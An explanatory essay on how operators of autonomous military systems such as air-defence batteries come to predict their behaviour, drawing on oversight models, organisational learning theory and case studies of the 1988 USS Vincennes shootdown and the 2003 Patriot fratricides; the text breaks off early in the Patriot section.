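# How military operators learn to understand and predict autonomous systems

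## What operators need to know, and two ways of learning from error

An autonomous system is a machine that, once someone activates it, chooses and carries out some actions without a further human command. Armed forces use a growing number of them, including missile batteries that pick out and engage incoming targets, aircraft that choose their own route, and drones that follow a vehicle after the radio link has dropped. The operator of such a system is the person who activates it, supervises it or can stop it. Operators do less by hand than the crew of an ordinary gun, but they have to know what the equipment is going to do next, which a gun crew hardly has to think about. When operators get that wrong, the machine may kill friendly forces or civilians, or let an attack through, before anyone steps in.

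Autonomy comes in degrees. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), which summarises some years of work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines autonomy as a system's latitude in how it achieves its goals. It distinguishes autonomy from intelligence, the ability to work out the best course of action. On this account, machines have autonomy because people decide to grant it, not because the machines become more intelligent.

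Human–machine teaming means dividing a task between people and machines that each act with some independence and must coordinate. An infantry soldier depends on a helmet and a map but does not coordinate with them, so the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* (2022), written by a committee that advises the US government, does not count such tools as part of the team.

### Approval, veto and limits set beforehand

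Suppose an army guards an airfield with a battery of interceptor missiles, simpler than any real one. Its radar detects aircraft and missiles out to 40 kilometres. Software combines the radar returns from each moving object into a record called a track, and labels the track friendly, unknown or hostile. The army has three ways to share out the decision to fire.

The system can require the operator to approve each action, so that the software recommends a launch but nothing is fired until the operator presses a key. It can instead give the operator a veto, so that the software launches automatically after a countdown unless the operator cancels. Or a commander can set limits before the watch begins on where, when and against what the battery may fire, and nobody reviews individual launches within those limits. Military writers often call the human "in the loop" when the operator must approve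 each action and "on the loop" when the operator has a veto.

Approval and a veto differ in what happens when the operator hesitates. If the operator is slow, distracted or unsure, the missile stays on its rail under approval but fires under a veto. An operator with a veto therefore has to predict, before the countdown runs out, that a launch is coming and that it would be a mistake. Limits require predicting further ahead, because the commander has to foresee in the morning what the software will do with anything that might cross the sector that night. But a working paper before the CCW GGE (2019), the UN group of government experts that discusses autonomous weapons, points out that limits on the task, environment, operating time and area also make the consequences of using an autonomous system more predictable.

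Real operations mix these arrangements. A crew may hold a veto while working within hours and sectors that a headquarters set the day before. Spazian and colleagues describe human control as spread along a chain of political leaders, developers, commanders and operators, many of whom make their decisions long before any attack.

A cancel key is not enough to give an operator control, though. Boardman and Butcher, writing for a NATO working group whose conclusions the National Academies reported, held that a person in meaningful control needs freedom to choose, the ability to affect what the system does, time to engage with it and alter its behaviour, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict both the system's behaviour and the effects of the environment. A cancel key helps an operator affect the system, but it doesn't provide more time or improve the operator's understanding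 or ability to predict.

### What the operator of one battery must know

To predict how the battery will respond to a track, its operator needs to know its purpose, its current mode, what its inputs are and which of them are working, the conditions it was designed for, the mistakes it usually makes, and how much time is left to intervene.

The battery is meant to protect the runway and the fuel store. Its software therefore ranks tracks by how soon they could reach those two places, so an aircraft flying straight at the runway goes to the top of the list whether its pilot wants to bomb the runway or land on it. An operator who thinks the battery guards "our airspace" will wrongly expect it to disregard the landing aircraft and engage the reconnaissance drone circling at 30 kilometres.

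A mode is a setting that changes what the system does by itself and what it leaves to the operator. In manual mode, this battery waits for approval before it launches. In automatic mode, its only other mode, it launches ten seconds after labelling a track hostile unless the operator cancels. The same red symbol appears in both modes, so an operator who comes on watch with the wrong mode in mind will expect the battery to wait when it is about to launch, or to launch when it is waiting for approval.

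The software labels each track using three inputs: the radar, a data link that brings in tracks from a neighbouring radar, and IFF (identification friend or foe), equipment that queries an aircraft electronically and reads its coded reply. It labels a track unknown if there is no valid reply, and hostile if an unknown track heads for the runway. If the IFF equipment breaks down, friendly aircraft receive no query and so send no reply. The operator then sees them labelled the same way as enemy aircraft. Besides learning the list of inputs on a course, operators need to know which ones are working at any given moment.

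The operating envelope is the range of conditions for which the makers designed and tested the system. They tested this one over flat ground, in dry weather, with at most twenty tracks at a time. It may work perfectly well on a wet night with forty tracks, but nobody knows whether it will, and the operator needs to understand that. More testing reduces this uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it. Spazian and colleagues warn that tests and risk assessments cannot necessarily validate a complex system against every problem it might meet in a complex environment, and they list mismatches between development data and deployment data among the most common problems.

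Operators also need to know the errors a system usually makes. When two aircraft fly close together, the battery's software merges them into one track, and when they part, one of them gets a new track with no history and, for some seconds, no identity. Crews learn about such errors through monitoring, which means watching the system in use and recording its behaviour over time, so that they notice when it differs from what they expected. Some failures will not be in any record. UNIDIR's researchers call these "known unknowns" because all autonomous systems fail sooner or later, so a crew can anticipate that harm may come, but not when or how.

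The time an operator has to intervene depends on the target's speed. An interceptor has to launch while its target is at least 20 kilometres away. A missile travelling at one kilometre per second goes from 40 to 20 kilometres away in 20 seconds. The software uses 10 of those seconds to form and label the track, which leaves 10 for the operator. An aircraft travelling at 250 metres per second takes 80 seconds to cover the same distance, which leaves 70. The makers chose the ten-second countdown with the missile in mind and then applied it to every hostile track. The operator therefore gets only 10 seconds to review a friendly aircraft mislabelled as hostile, even though its speed would have allowed 70.

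### Mental models, and whether a machine is a teammate

The operator has to hold all of this in a mental model, an internal picture of how the system works that the operator uses to predict what it will do. According to the National Academies, mental models shared by members of a human team let each of them anticipate what the others need and will do next, and often strongly affect performance. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for the US Army, reports that soldiers in the best small units recognise one another in the dark by silhouette and gait, and that the best staffs have absorbed their commander's style. People build that sort of knowledge over months of living together, and it helps that they are all human. The battery's crew has neither advantage in learning how the battery behaves, and a software update can change that behaviour overnight.

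This is one reason some people dislike the word "team". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks that talk of teammates will mislead users and then disappoint them. He would rather call the machines supertools or active appliances, to make it plain that they serve human goals and that humans stay in charge. The National Academies committee, which sets out his case, grants that it has merit but keeps the metaphor. It argues that a team member need not be human, since armed forces have long worked with birds and other animals. It also argues that a team is defined by its members' dependence on one another, and that the word doesn't imply equal authority or abilities. It cites work on disaster response in which a search dog or a drone belongs to the team even though it doesn't search the way a person would.

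Shneiderman's worry seems to have some force on the narrower matter of prediction. A human colleague at the console would hesitate over a track that behaves like a transport coming in to land, and an operator who thinks of the battery as a colleague may wrongly expect it to hesitate too. The committee's reply holds up only if crews learn how unlike a person this team member is, and the committee concedes that current AI systems fall substantially short of an effective teammate. It also qualifies the common assumption that people and AI together outperform either alone, judging that this will be true only if the people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output, and exert control in time. That judgment is expert opinion drawn from a large literature, and no single experiment tested the four conditions together.

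### Predictable is not the same as understood

Predictability is how well a person can anticipate a system's response in a given situation, and understandability is how well they can grasp why it responds that way. *The Black Box, Unlocked*, UNIDIR's study of both (Holland Michel, 2020), starts from the common demand that military AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. A system can meet either part of this demand without meeting the other.

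A crew can learn to predict a system without understanding it. Suppose a battery always drops a track that descends below 100 metres over the lake. The crew has seen this happen two hundred times and confidently expects it to happen again, but nobody on the crew knows why. The software filters out slow returns near water because waves produce them. The crew's predictions serve it well until the lake freezes and there are no more waves.

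Suppose a crew understands the system completely and knows that it labels a track hostile when it receives no valid IFF reply from an aircraft on course for the runway. Whether a reply gets through depends on whether the aircraft's wing masks its antenna in a turn, and the crew cannot see the antenna. They therefore cannot say whether the label will change on the next approach, even though they know exactly why it changes. According to the working paper before the CCW GGE, all autonomous systems are unpredictable to a degree because the environment triggers them.

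Article 36, a British disarmament organisation that wants a ban on systems their operators cannot effectively understand, says a commander should know what falls within the weapon's target profile, including things nobody means to hit, and how the weapon will operate in the environment at hand. The commander does not have to be a programmer. That standard seems about right for the battery. The crew can do without the filter's source code, but if they had known that "it drops slow things near water", they could have worked out what a frozen lake might change. Experience shows operators what the system has done so far, while even a rough explanation gives them some idea of when the pattern will break.

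Spazian and colleagues, drawing on Holland Michel's study, stress that predictability and understandability have no universal measure because both depend on who is using the system and where. A maker therefore cannot certify the battery as predictable for every crew, since a crew with two years on the same plain may be able to predict what it will do when a crew with two weeks in a busy port cannot. Spazian and colleagues add that systems become harder to understand and anticipate as they and their surroundings grow more complex, so a duty to understand them may place a heavier burden on users than conventional weapons do.

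### What designers aim for

Part of that burden falls on the people who build the controls. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), written at the non-profit research organisation MITRE with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, condenses the research literature into ten themes for them. Three of these closely match what the battery's operator lacks.

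Observability means that the operator can see what the automation is doing, how far it has got with the task, and what information and calculations its recommendations are based on. On the battery, a designer would put the state of the IFF equipment right beside the label that depends on it. Predictability, as the guide uses the word, means that the screen also shows what the system is going to do and how the situation will look if nothing changes, for example "launch at track 14 in eight seconds". The UN debates use the word slightly differently, for how the system responds rather than what its screen shows, so even a quite erratic system could be predictable in the guide's sense if it displayed its next move in advance. Directability means that people can easily redirect the system, stop it, switch between levels of autonomy or take over by hand. The guide's two reasons for it are that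 humans will sometimes have information the system lacks and that they are responsible for the outcome. The battery's operator would want a way to mark a track as friendly that the system would not override, and a key that cancels a single launch.

The broader term "transparency" covers what the interface shows of the system's state, reasons, expected results and uncertainty. Experiments are needed to determine whether more transparency always helps.

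Good displays should produce calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches the system's reliability in the current situation. If the battery's labels are right 99 times in 100 when the IFF equipment works but 80 times in 100 when it doesn't, a crew that has learned "about 95 per cent" will trust the labels too little on most days and far too much when the equipment fails. McDermott and colleagues therefore want the system to show its sources, limits and uncertainty, so that users can tell when to rely on it, when to watch it more closely, and when its performance has become unacceptable.

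Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, works against this. The operator hears the control tower announce a transport on final approach, but sees "hostile" on the screen and lets the countdown run. Spazian and colleagues note that redundant safeguards can in some cases add complexity or undermine the operator's oversight, presumably because a second automatic check gives the operator another reason not to examine the evidence. Long, quiet watches make it even harder for the operator to do so.

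### Single-loop and double-loop learning

Much of what operators and their superiors do not know about a system comes to light only when something goes wrong, and then a good deal depends on what sort of correction follows. The usual vocabulary for this comes from two American scholars of organisations, Chris Argyris and Donald Schön. Argyris, in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, a paper of 1977 reprinted in 1982, counts an organisation as learning to the extent that it identifies and corrects errors. A thermostat that switches the heating on and off to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit corrects errors all day long and never questions the 68. That is single-loop learning: correcting an error while leaving the goals, rules and assumptions behind the action as they are. Double-loop learning corrects an error by also questioning and changing those goals, rules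 and assumptions, as if the thermostat could ask whether 68 was a sensible order. (These loops have nothing to do with the "human in the loop".)

In their 1978 book, quoted in Smith's *Chris Argyris* (2001), Argyris and Schön write that double-loop learning in organisations involves "the modification of an organization's underlying norms, policies and objectives". They argue that people act to keep certain things, which they call governing variables, within acceptable limits. In an example from Robinson's *Single and Double Loop Learning*, a supervisor wants to persuade an employee that his work is poor but also wants to spare his feelings, so he buries the criticism in praise, and the employee carries on as before. Looking for cleverer wording would be single-loop learning. For double-loop learning, the supervisor would have to ask whether any balance of persuading and protecting can deliver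 bad news.

Argyris thought that most organisations suppress double-loop learning, often without realising it. In his account, skilled people follow routines they no longer consciously notice, and they hold on to them firmly. Managers cannot watch everything, so they set standards and step in when results fall outside them. The information that reaches the top therefore describes results but not how they came about. Argyris also blamed fear. The people he studied tried to stay in control, to win and to keep negative feelings out of sight, whatever open-minded principles they professed. In such organisations, people correct an error if its discovery threatens nobody much, but if it would expose someone or break a norm of the organisation, they hide the error and conceal that they have done so.

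Tighter control tends to make this worse. Argyris describes a newspaper whose senior managers, caught in win-or-lose rivalry, relied on a clearer structure and a stricter financial information system. A year later some errors were gone, but the harder ones were hidden inside the new system. He also mentions employees who watched an information system produce errors and let them through as the costs mounted. This should concern anyone who plans to rely on operators as a safeguard. Robinson adds two causes that do not depend on fear. Delays and interactions make it hard to see what caused what, and human memory favours whatever confirms existing beliefs.

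Smith says that Argyris and people sympathetic to him did most of the research, and that the theory treats politics as something to keep out of learning, although organisations may be political throughout. The 1977 paper is also about management information systems, not weapons. Still, one of its points applies almost unchanged to the battery. A headquarters that reads "operator failed to cancel" learns the result but not how it came about. The crew could have explained how many menus lie between the hostile label and the track's history, if anyone had asked and if it had been safe to answer.

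### One misidentified aircraft

Two friendly transports are flying home close together, and the battery's software merges them into one track. The IFF equipment failed an hour earlier, and a lamp on a maintenance panel behind the operator shows the failure. At 35 kilometres the transports separate. One of them gets a new track with no history and no IFF reply, and it is heading for the runway, so the software labels it hostile. The operator has ten seconds to cancel the engagement but believes the label and does not cancel, and the interceptor destroys the aircraft.

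The army retrains the crew. Operators learn to suspect any track that appears right next to another, and they practise with the cancel key until they can find it without looking. Technicians move the lamp to the main screen, and the makers change the software so that both tracks keep the old identity after a split. These repairs are sensible, and any of them might prevent the next accident of this kind. But they are all single-loop learning, because they leave in place the belief that a person with a veto can catch a wrong label in ten seconds.

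A double-loop inquiry would test that belief by timing each step. Suppose the operator needs three seconds to notice the label, four to call up the track's history and fifteen to raise the tower by radio, for a total of twenty-two. A veto that depended on the tower's answer could not then have worked, however much the operator had practiced with the key. The army might then require approval only for slow tracks, where seventy seconds are available. It might close a corridor to the battery's fire whenever transports are due. Or it might acknowledge in its rules that the battery effectively acts alone against fast missiles, and move the human decision to the limits a commander sets beforehand.

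Robinson warns against assuming that double-loop learning is generally better, since a change of method is enough to correct some errors. For example, if the accident happened only because a lamp was in the wrong place, the army would only need to move it.

A more awkward objection is that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. If the army lengthens the countdown from ten seconds to thirty for slow tracks, it may have adjusted a setting, or it may have conceded that its idea of a veto was wrong. Retraining can also be either kind. A course that drills the old procedure harder changes no assumption, but one that teaches crews to expect wrong labels, when the old course taught them to rely on the labels, surely does. Smith distrusts such either-or models and suspects that the interesting cases lie in between. In a systematic review, *Revitalizing double-loop learning in organizational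 contexts*, Caceres Auqui and Furlan (2023) find that people cite the idea widely but that it has had only a superficial effect on the literature and on practice.

A usable test for double-loop learning is whether a governing assumption changed. To apply it, one writes down an assumption that the design, the rules or the training relied on before the error and that could turn out to be false, such as "an operator can veto a wrong launch within ten seconds". Then one checks whether they still rely on it afterwards. The thirty-second countdown drops that assumption for slow tracks but keeps another, "a veto is protection enough", so the result depends on which assumption one tests, and one has to name it. The test is also a little unfair to an army that examines its assumption honestly, finds it sound and keeps it, because that army gets no credit for double-loop learning even though it has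 done the questioning. Accident investigators and weapons programmes seldom use either term, so in most real cases the label is an outsider's interpretation of what they changed, not their own finding.

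## USS Vincennes, 1988: a display that hid what the operator needed

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an Airbus climbing out of Bandar Abbas, in southern Iran, and killed all 290 people aboard. The captain and his air-warfare officers believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. Unlike the imaginary battery in the previous section, which mislabelled a friendly aircraft, the ship's computers had the correct data. From take-off to impact they recorded a steadily climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code.

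Investigators know this because the ship recorded its radar and computer data on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the tapes with the crew's testimony in an inquiry, which the US Department of Defense published as *Formal investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Before the report came out, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had repeated the crew's version to the public, saying that the plane was diving and outside its usual air corridor. Both claims were wrong, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

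### What Aegis did by itself

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system built around a long-range radar. USS Gettysburg, the cruiser that shot down an American fighter in 2024, carried it too. Aegis detects aircraft, gives each one a numbered track and follows several hundred tracks at once. It also exchanges tracks with other ships over a data link called Link 11. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding writes in *Machine Failing* that Aegis could automate much of the sequence from tracking to firing. That morning, though, the crew had to approve the launch, and no missile would leave the ship until the captain, Will Rogers, turned a key.

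The crew had to decide what kind of aircraft an Aegis track was. Crowe stressed that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify aircraft types, and the radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one. They had to infer identity from course, speed, altitude, radio replies, radar emissions and IFF codes.

The crew in the combat information centre faced four large screens showing a map, with a symbol for each track and a line for its course and speed. The screens could not show altitude in real time, so an operator had to read it from a small text readout on a console. To call up a track on the readout, the operator either typed in its number or "hooked" it, as the crew put it, by moving a marker onto it with a trackball and pressing a button. A separate device, the remote control indicator, let operators send their own IFF queries.

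### Seven minutes

When Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, took off for Dubai, the Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes, in its first combat. Headquarters had warned of Iranian attacks around the Fourth of July weekend and had reported that F-14s had moved to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the American ship USS Stark. Flight 655 left 27 minutes late, so it did not obviously match the timetable in the combat information centre.

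The recorded figures below come from the tapes, with ranges in nautical miles from the Vincennes.

| Local time | What the system recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, 900 feet | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy". |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor has checked the airline timetable. |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first warning, on the military distress frequency. |
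| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14. Someone tags the track "F-14" on a large screen. One of the ship's two guns jams. |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. An officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and the captain raises a hand to show that he has heard. |
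| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire. Several operators later remember the altitude falling from about this point. |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, then 14 miles, 12,000 feet | The captain's air-warfare adviser hears repeated reports of falling altitude. The captain decides to fire. |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet at launch | The missiles hit 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet. |

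Rogers knew of the possible threat for about three minutes and forty seconds before he decided to fire. For much of that time he was watching the gunboats, which he thought were more dangerous. The ship made a full-rudder turn at 30 knots to bring its working gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks.

The aircraft never answered the ship's warnings, and the crew took its silence as a sign that it was hostile. Fogarty thought the pilot, busy climbing and talking to two air traffic controllers, was probably not listening to the civil distress frequency. The Vincennes also addressed its warnings to an "unknown aircraft" or an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot would have had little reason to think they were meant for him.

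### Altitude without a trend

The tapes show the Airbus climbing all the way. But in the last minute or so, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer reporting to the captain's team over an internal voice circuit, announced that it was descending. Three other watchstanders also believed it was descending, though perhaps not independently. One operator remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at a range of ten miles and said he had not been able to get the figure out of his mind, but the system had recorded 12,950 feet.

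The readout gave altitude as a single number. To learn whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to remember an earlier number and compare the two, while also following a gunfight and several voice circuits. An arrow or a rate of climb would have shown him directly. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had pressed for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system, and he told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about the indicator. The account of the argument is Jaffe's own recollection from years later, but the display certainly lacked the indicator.

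Fogarty offered two guesses about why the crew thought the climbing aircraft was descending. The coordinator may have called out only ranges, which his listeners took for altitudes, or he may have misread his own readout and swapped the two. Either mistake was easy to make because, in the final minute, the range in miles and the altitude in thousands of feet were both between about nine and fifteen. A countdown of "eleven, ten, nine" could describe an aircraft getting closer or one losing altitude.

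The 7,800 feet may have been the Airbus's altitude as its wreckage fell. The air control supervisor remembered the same figure, and Fogarty matched it to the plane's height 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

### A track number that changed hands

Captain Rogers had another explanation for the descent. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, reconstructed it largely from interviews with him. The Vincennes first assigned the Airbus track number 4474. USS Sides, a frigate 18 miles away, picked up the same aircraft and entered it on the data link as 4131. Aegis identified the two tracks as one aircraft, kept 4131 and returned 4474 to the pool of unused numbers. It was designed to do this, and it did so without alerting anyone.

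Another American ship then assigned track number 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft far away over the Gulf of Oman. In Rogers's account, he asked what 4474 was doing as the Airbus neared 20 miles, and somebody typed that number into a console instead of selecting the Airbus's symbol on the screen. The readout showed the A-6 descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots, but the crew thought the figures described the aircraft approaching them.

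Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks on Link 11, reasoning that no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once. But Rogers described a different mix-up, in which the number 4474 passed from one aircraft to another, and Fogarty's own timeline supports part of that account. At 10:22 an operator on the Vincennes hooked track 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet, flying at 448 knots. The speed also suggests a mix-up, because the identification supervisor remembered the "F-14" flying at 445 knots and the Airbus never exceeded 385.

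Dotterway tried to settle the question statistically. In the system's data for the approach, altitude and range have a correlation of only −0.293 if the 4474 reading from 10:22 is included, and −0.997 if it is left out. (A value of −1 would mean that altitude rose at a constant rate as range fell.) She is surely right that the odd reading belongs to a second aircraft, but its bearing and range already prove that. The correlation cannot show that anyone reported the A-6's figures to the captain. The only evidence for that is Rogers's word, and he had an obvious interest in the answer. Five seconds on one console also would not easily explain a series of reports that continued until launch. The renumbering was still clearly a defect, because an operator who asked for a track by the number he knew could get a different aircraft without any warning.

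### An IFF reading from the airfield

The crew identified the unknown aircraft as an F-14 because of an IFF reading. IFF queries aircraft in several modes. Airliners and military aircraft can both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The Airbus replied in Mode III with code 6760 throughout its flight, and its makers had never delivered an Airbus with Mode II. But at 10:20 the identification supervisor reported Mode II, code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

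He had taken the reading from the remote control indicator, which picked up replies only from a patch of sky that the operator selected with a "range gate". When the supervisor hooked the Airbus at take-off, the gate settled over Bandar Abbas. The symbol on his screen then followed the aircraft towards the ship, but the gate stayed where it was until somebody moved it by hand. He left the track hooked for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. A signal from so low and far away would not normally have reached the ship, but that day a layer of air near the sea was trapping radio waves and carrying them further than usual.

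Aegis never attached a Mode II reply to the Airbus. It matched each IFF reply it accepted to a track, whereas the remote control indicator displayed the replies it received and left the operator to match them to tracks. The crew therefore had two sources of IFF information, one of which could be picking up replies from somewhere other than the aircraft's position. Nothing required anyone to reconcile them. The tactical information coordinator did query the aircraft again after the F-14 report and got only Mode III, but the tag stayed on the screen.

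The display of the airway had a similar but smaller fault. The airway was 20 miles wide, and the Airbus was inside it, a little over three miles from the centre. The large screen in front of the captain's adviser showed the airway as a single line, slightly out of place. Rogers counted the aircraft's distance from the centreline as a reason for suspicion because, in his experience, airliners kept to the middle.

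### Stress or design

Before the inquiry's findings came out, Time reported, under the headline *blaming men not machines*, that the Pentagon was attributing the disaster to overwrought sailors who had misread good data. A fair amount of evidence supports this explanation. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, noted that the captain's air-warfare adviser had a readout in front of him that would have shown the aircraft's altitude rising. The adviser did not look at it, although the reports reaching him had become shouts. He said he knew the men making the reports and had no reason to doubt them.

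The case of the frigate Sides makes it harder to blame the equipment alone. Her captain judged the same aircraft to be no threat, and two of her crew remembered identifying it as a regular airline flight. But the Sides was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not heading for her, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the displays from the effect of the ships' different situations.

Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the coordinator was convinced he was facing an F-14, he unconsciously altered what he saw to fit the attack he expected. This is plausible, but they arrived after the hearings had closed and were addressing a discrepancy that nobody could otherwise explain. Fogarty wrote only that stress and unconscious distortion may have played a major role.

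The way Captain Rogers had arranged his team also weakened the checks on such a mistake. For operations in the Gulf, he moved his best air-warfare officer from the usual coordinator's console to a seat beside his own, and gave him the extra job of reporting to headquarters by radio. A less experienced officer, who had not finished qualifying, took over the console. Crist thought this removed a second check on the operators' reports. So many people had plugged into the main voice circuit that it degraded, and the crew had to keep switching to another.

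The first argument against the design is that each of the crew's wrong beliefs can be traced through the equipment. Stress may explain why a tired operator fails to check a code, but it doesn't explain why the device was picking up signals from an airfield. Dotterway also thought stress mattered less than the Navy claimed, and blamed the failure to tell two aircraft apart. There had also been warnings that the tests of Aegis were too easy. A General Accounting Office report, which Ding discusses, found that crews in the trials could work out roughly when a test threat would appear and from which direction. The office did its interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight did not shape that criticism.

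The explanations seem to fit different errors. Design explains the IFF reading much better than the crew's expectations do, because the supervisor reported a code that really was on his device and had little reason to suspect it. The crew's expectations must explain more of the altitude error. A missing trend arrow makes it easy to get one reading wrong, but anyone who looked again would have seen a higher number than the one being shouted. If Rogers is right about the renumbered track, the display was to blame for the first false report of a descent, though the crew was largely responsible for what followed.

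Senior officers disagreed about whether any of this decided the outcome. Crowe thought the errors had probably changed nothing. He reasoned that without the F-14 label, the track would still have been "unidentified, assumed hostile", closing on the ship from a military airfield during a battle and not answering warnings, and that even an aircraft at 13,000 feet could have attacked. Crist thought the last report, of a rapid descent towards the ship, may have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his computers.

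Crist and Fogarty are more convincing here. Rogers had already let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point at which he had said he would fire, which suggests he was still open to persuasion. Fogarty judged that altitude was one of the most useful signs in those waters that an aircraft was not hostile.

### What the Navy changed

Fogarty found that Aegis had "functioned as designed" and recommended no discipline, but he asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to look for a way to make the range gate follow a hooked track. He also wanted better training for IFF operators, and exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners close to simulated attackers. On the Vincennes, he wanted the coordinator's position strengthened and the captain's adviser relieved of radio duty.

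Crowe, who had visited a mock-up of the system with Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci, went further on the displays. He thought a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest, and suggested that the large screens might show whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending", nearly what Jaffe had asked for more than a decade earlier. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* that Carlucci promised modified displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators, which would address problems with both the equipment and the people.

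The larger response was Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme sponsored by the Office of Naval Research. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, who worked on its training side, say it began because of the Vincennes and Stark incidents. Its researchers built a simulated combat information centre and ran teams through air-defence scenarios, varying the workload and the ambiguity of the contacts. They recorded what each team member did.

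This work produced a prototype set of displays in six modules. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison (1996), in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, explain that they started from the mental strategies people use in such decisions, chose interface principles to compensate for the limits of human attention and memory, and worked extensively with subject-matter experts. They focused on two strategies. In recognition-primed decision making, an experienced officer sees that a situation resembles a familiar one and acts on the response that goes with it. In explanation-based reasoning, the officer builds a story that accounts for the evidence. Either strategy can lead to an error like the one on the Vincennes if the officer holds on to a familiar pattern or a good story despite evidence against it. The prototype therefore combined data for particular judgements, whereas the old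 readout had left officers to collect and compare the numbers themselves.

The researchers first tested existing equipment in scenarios set on a peacekeeping mission in crowded coastal waters. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, concluded that existing systems served even experienced decision makers poorly. This matters for the argument about blame. If experienced officers struggled even in a laboratory, where nobody was shooting at them, the trouble on the Vincennes was not peculiar to one frightened crew. But the baseline tests measured only the old displays, so they don't show how many errors the new ones would have prevented or whether they would have saved Flight 655.

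TADMUS also addressed operator training. McCarthy and colleagues describe a self-paced trainer that taught facts and procedures for tactical decisions, at a time when smaller budgets and crews were pushing the Navy towards training aboard ship. Johnston, Paris and Smith report in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that, after seven years, the programme was planning a last phase in which researchers would study displays and training together.

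Progress in getting the new displays to the fleet looks slow. In September 1998, ten years after the shootdown, *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress decision support system* (Schmorrow, 1998) was still examining how usable they were. A prototype at that stage may influence later equipment, but it does not yet fix the console that an operator uses at sea.

### Which assumptions survived

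The terms single-loop and double-loop are not the Navy's. Aegis's builders and Fogarty both seem to have assumed that a crew will have the right picture if the right data are somewhere in the system. Fogarty's repairs to the range gate and the large screens leave that assumption unchanged, as does psychological screening, which looks for people better able to cope with the existing displays. These measures are all single-loop learning, though some were overdue.

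The TADMUS researchers gave up the assumption. They asked how officers reach a judgement under pressure and designed the display around that, which counts as double-loop learning on their part. The claim is weaker for the Navy as a whole, because an organisation that still has the old readout on its ships after its laboratory has found a better idea has only partly changed its assumption.

Fogarty came close to questioning a second assumption, that a warship beside a busy airport can identify aircraft quickly enough to defend itself under the usual rules. He wrote that the Navy's tools for telling friend from foe were meant mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often reach further and react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target. But most of his remedies were for others to carry out. He wanted airliners to cross the Gulf above 25,000 feet and the international aviation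 authorities to redraw their routes, and he recommended no change to the rules of engagement.

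## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: trained to trust, not to predict

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the computers of the American Patriot air and missile defence system reported incoming missiles where there were none, and the soldiers operating it believed them. Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the three airmen aboard. In the Vincennes shootdown, by contrast, the ship's computers had held the right data about the airliner.

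The US Army's boards of inquiry wrote classified reports. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the Army's chief of air defence artillery, asked Hawley's team to explain how such accidents had become almost inevitable in the branch.

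### Two modes, one of them borrowed

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a van where two people run engagements. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force headquarters above it can authorise the batteries to fire.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) divides an engagement into four steps. First, the radar detects an object and the software classifies it, while the crew add what they know from other sources. Second, the crew judge whether the object is hostile and whether the rules of engagement allow them to attack it. The third step is the decision to fire. In the fourth, a missile manoeuvres towards the target, and an operator can still abort it.

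As on the imaginary battery at the airfield, an operator must approve a shot in semi-automatic mode and can veto one in automatic mode. But once a Patriot crew had switched on automatic mode, they had few chances to influence how the software chose and engaged targets.

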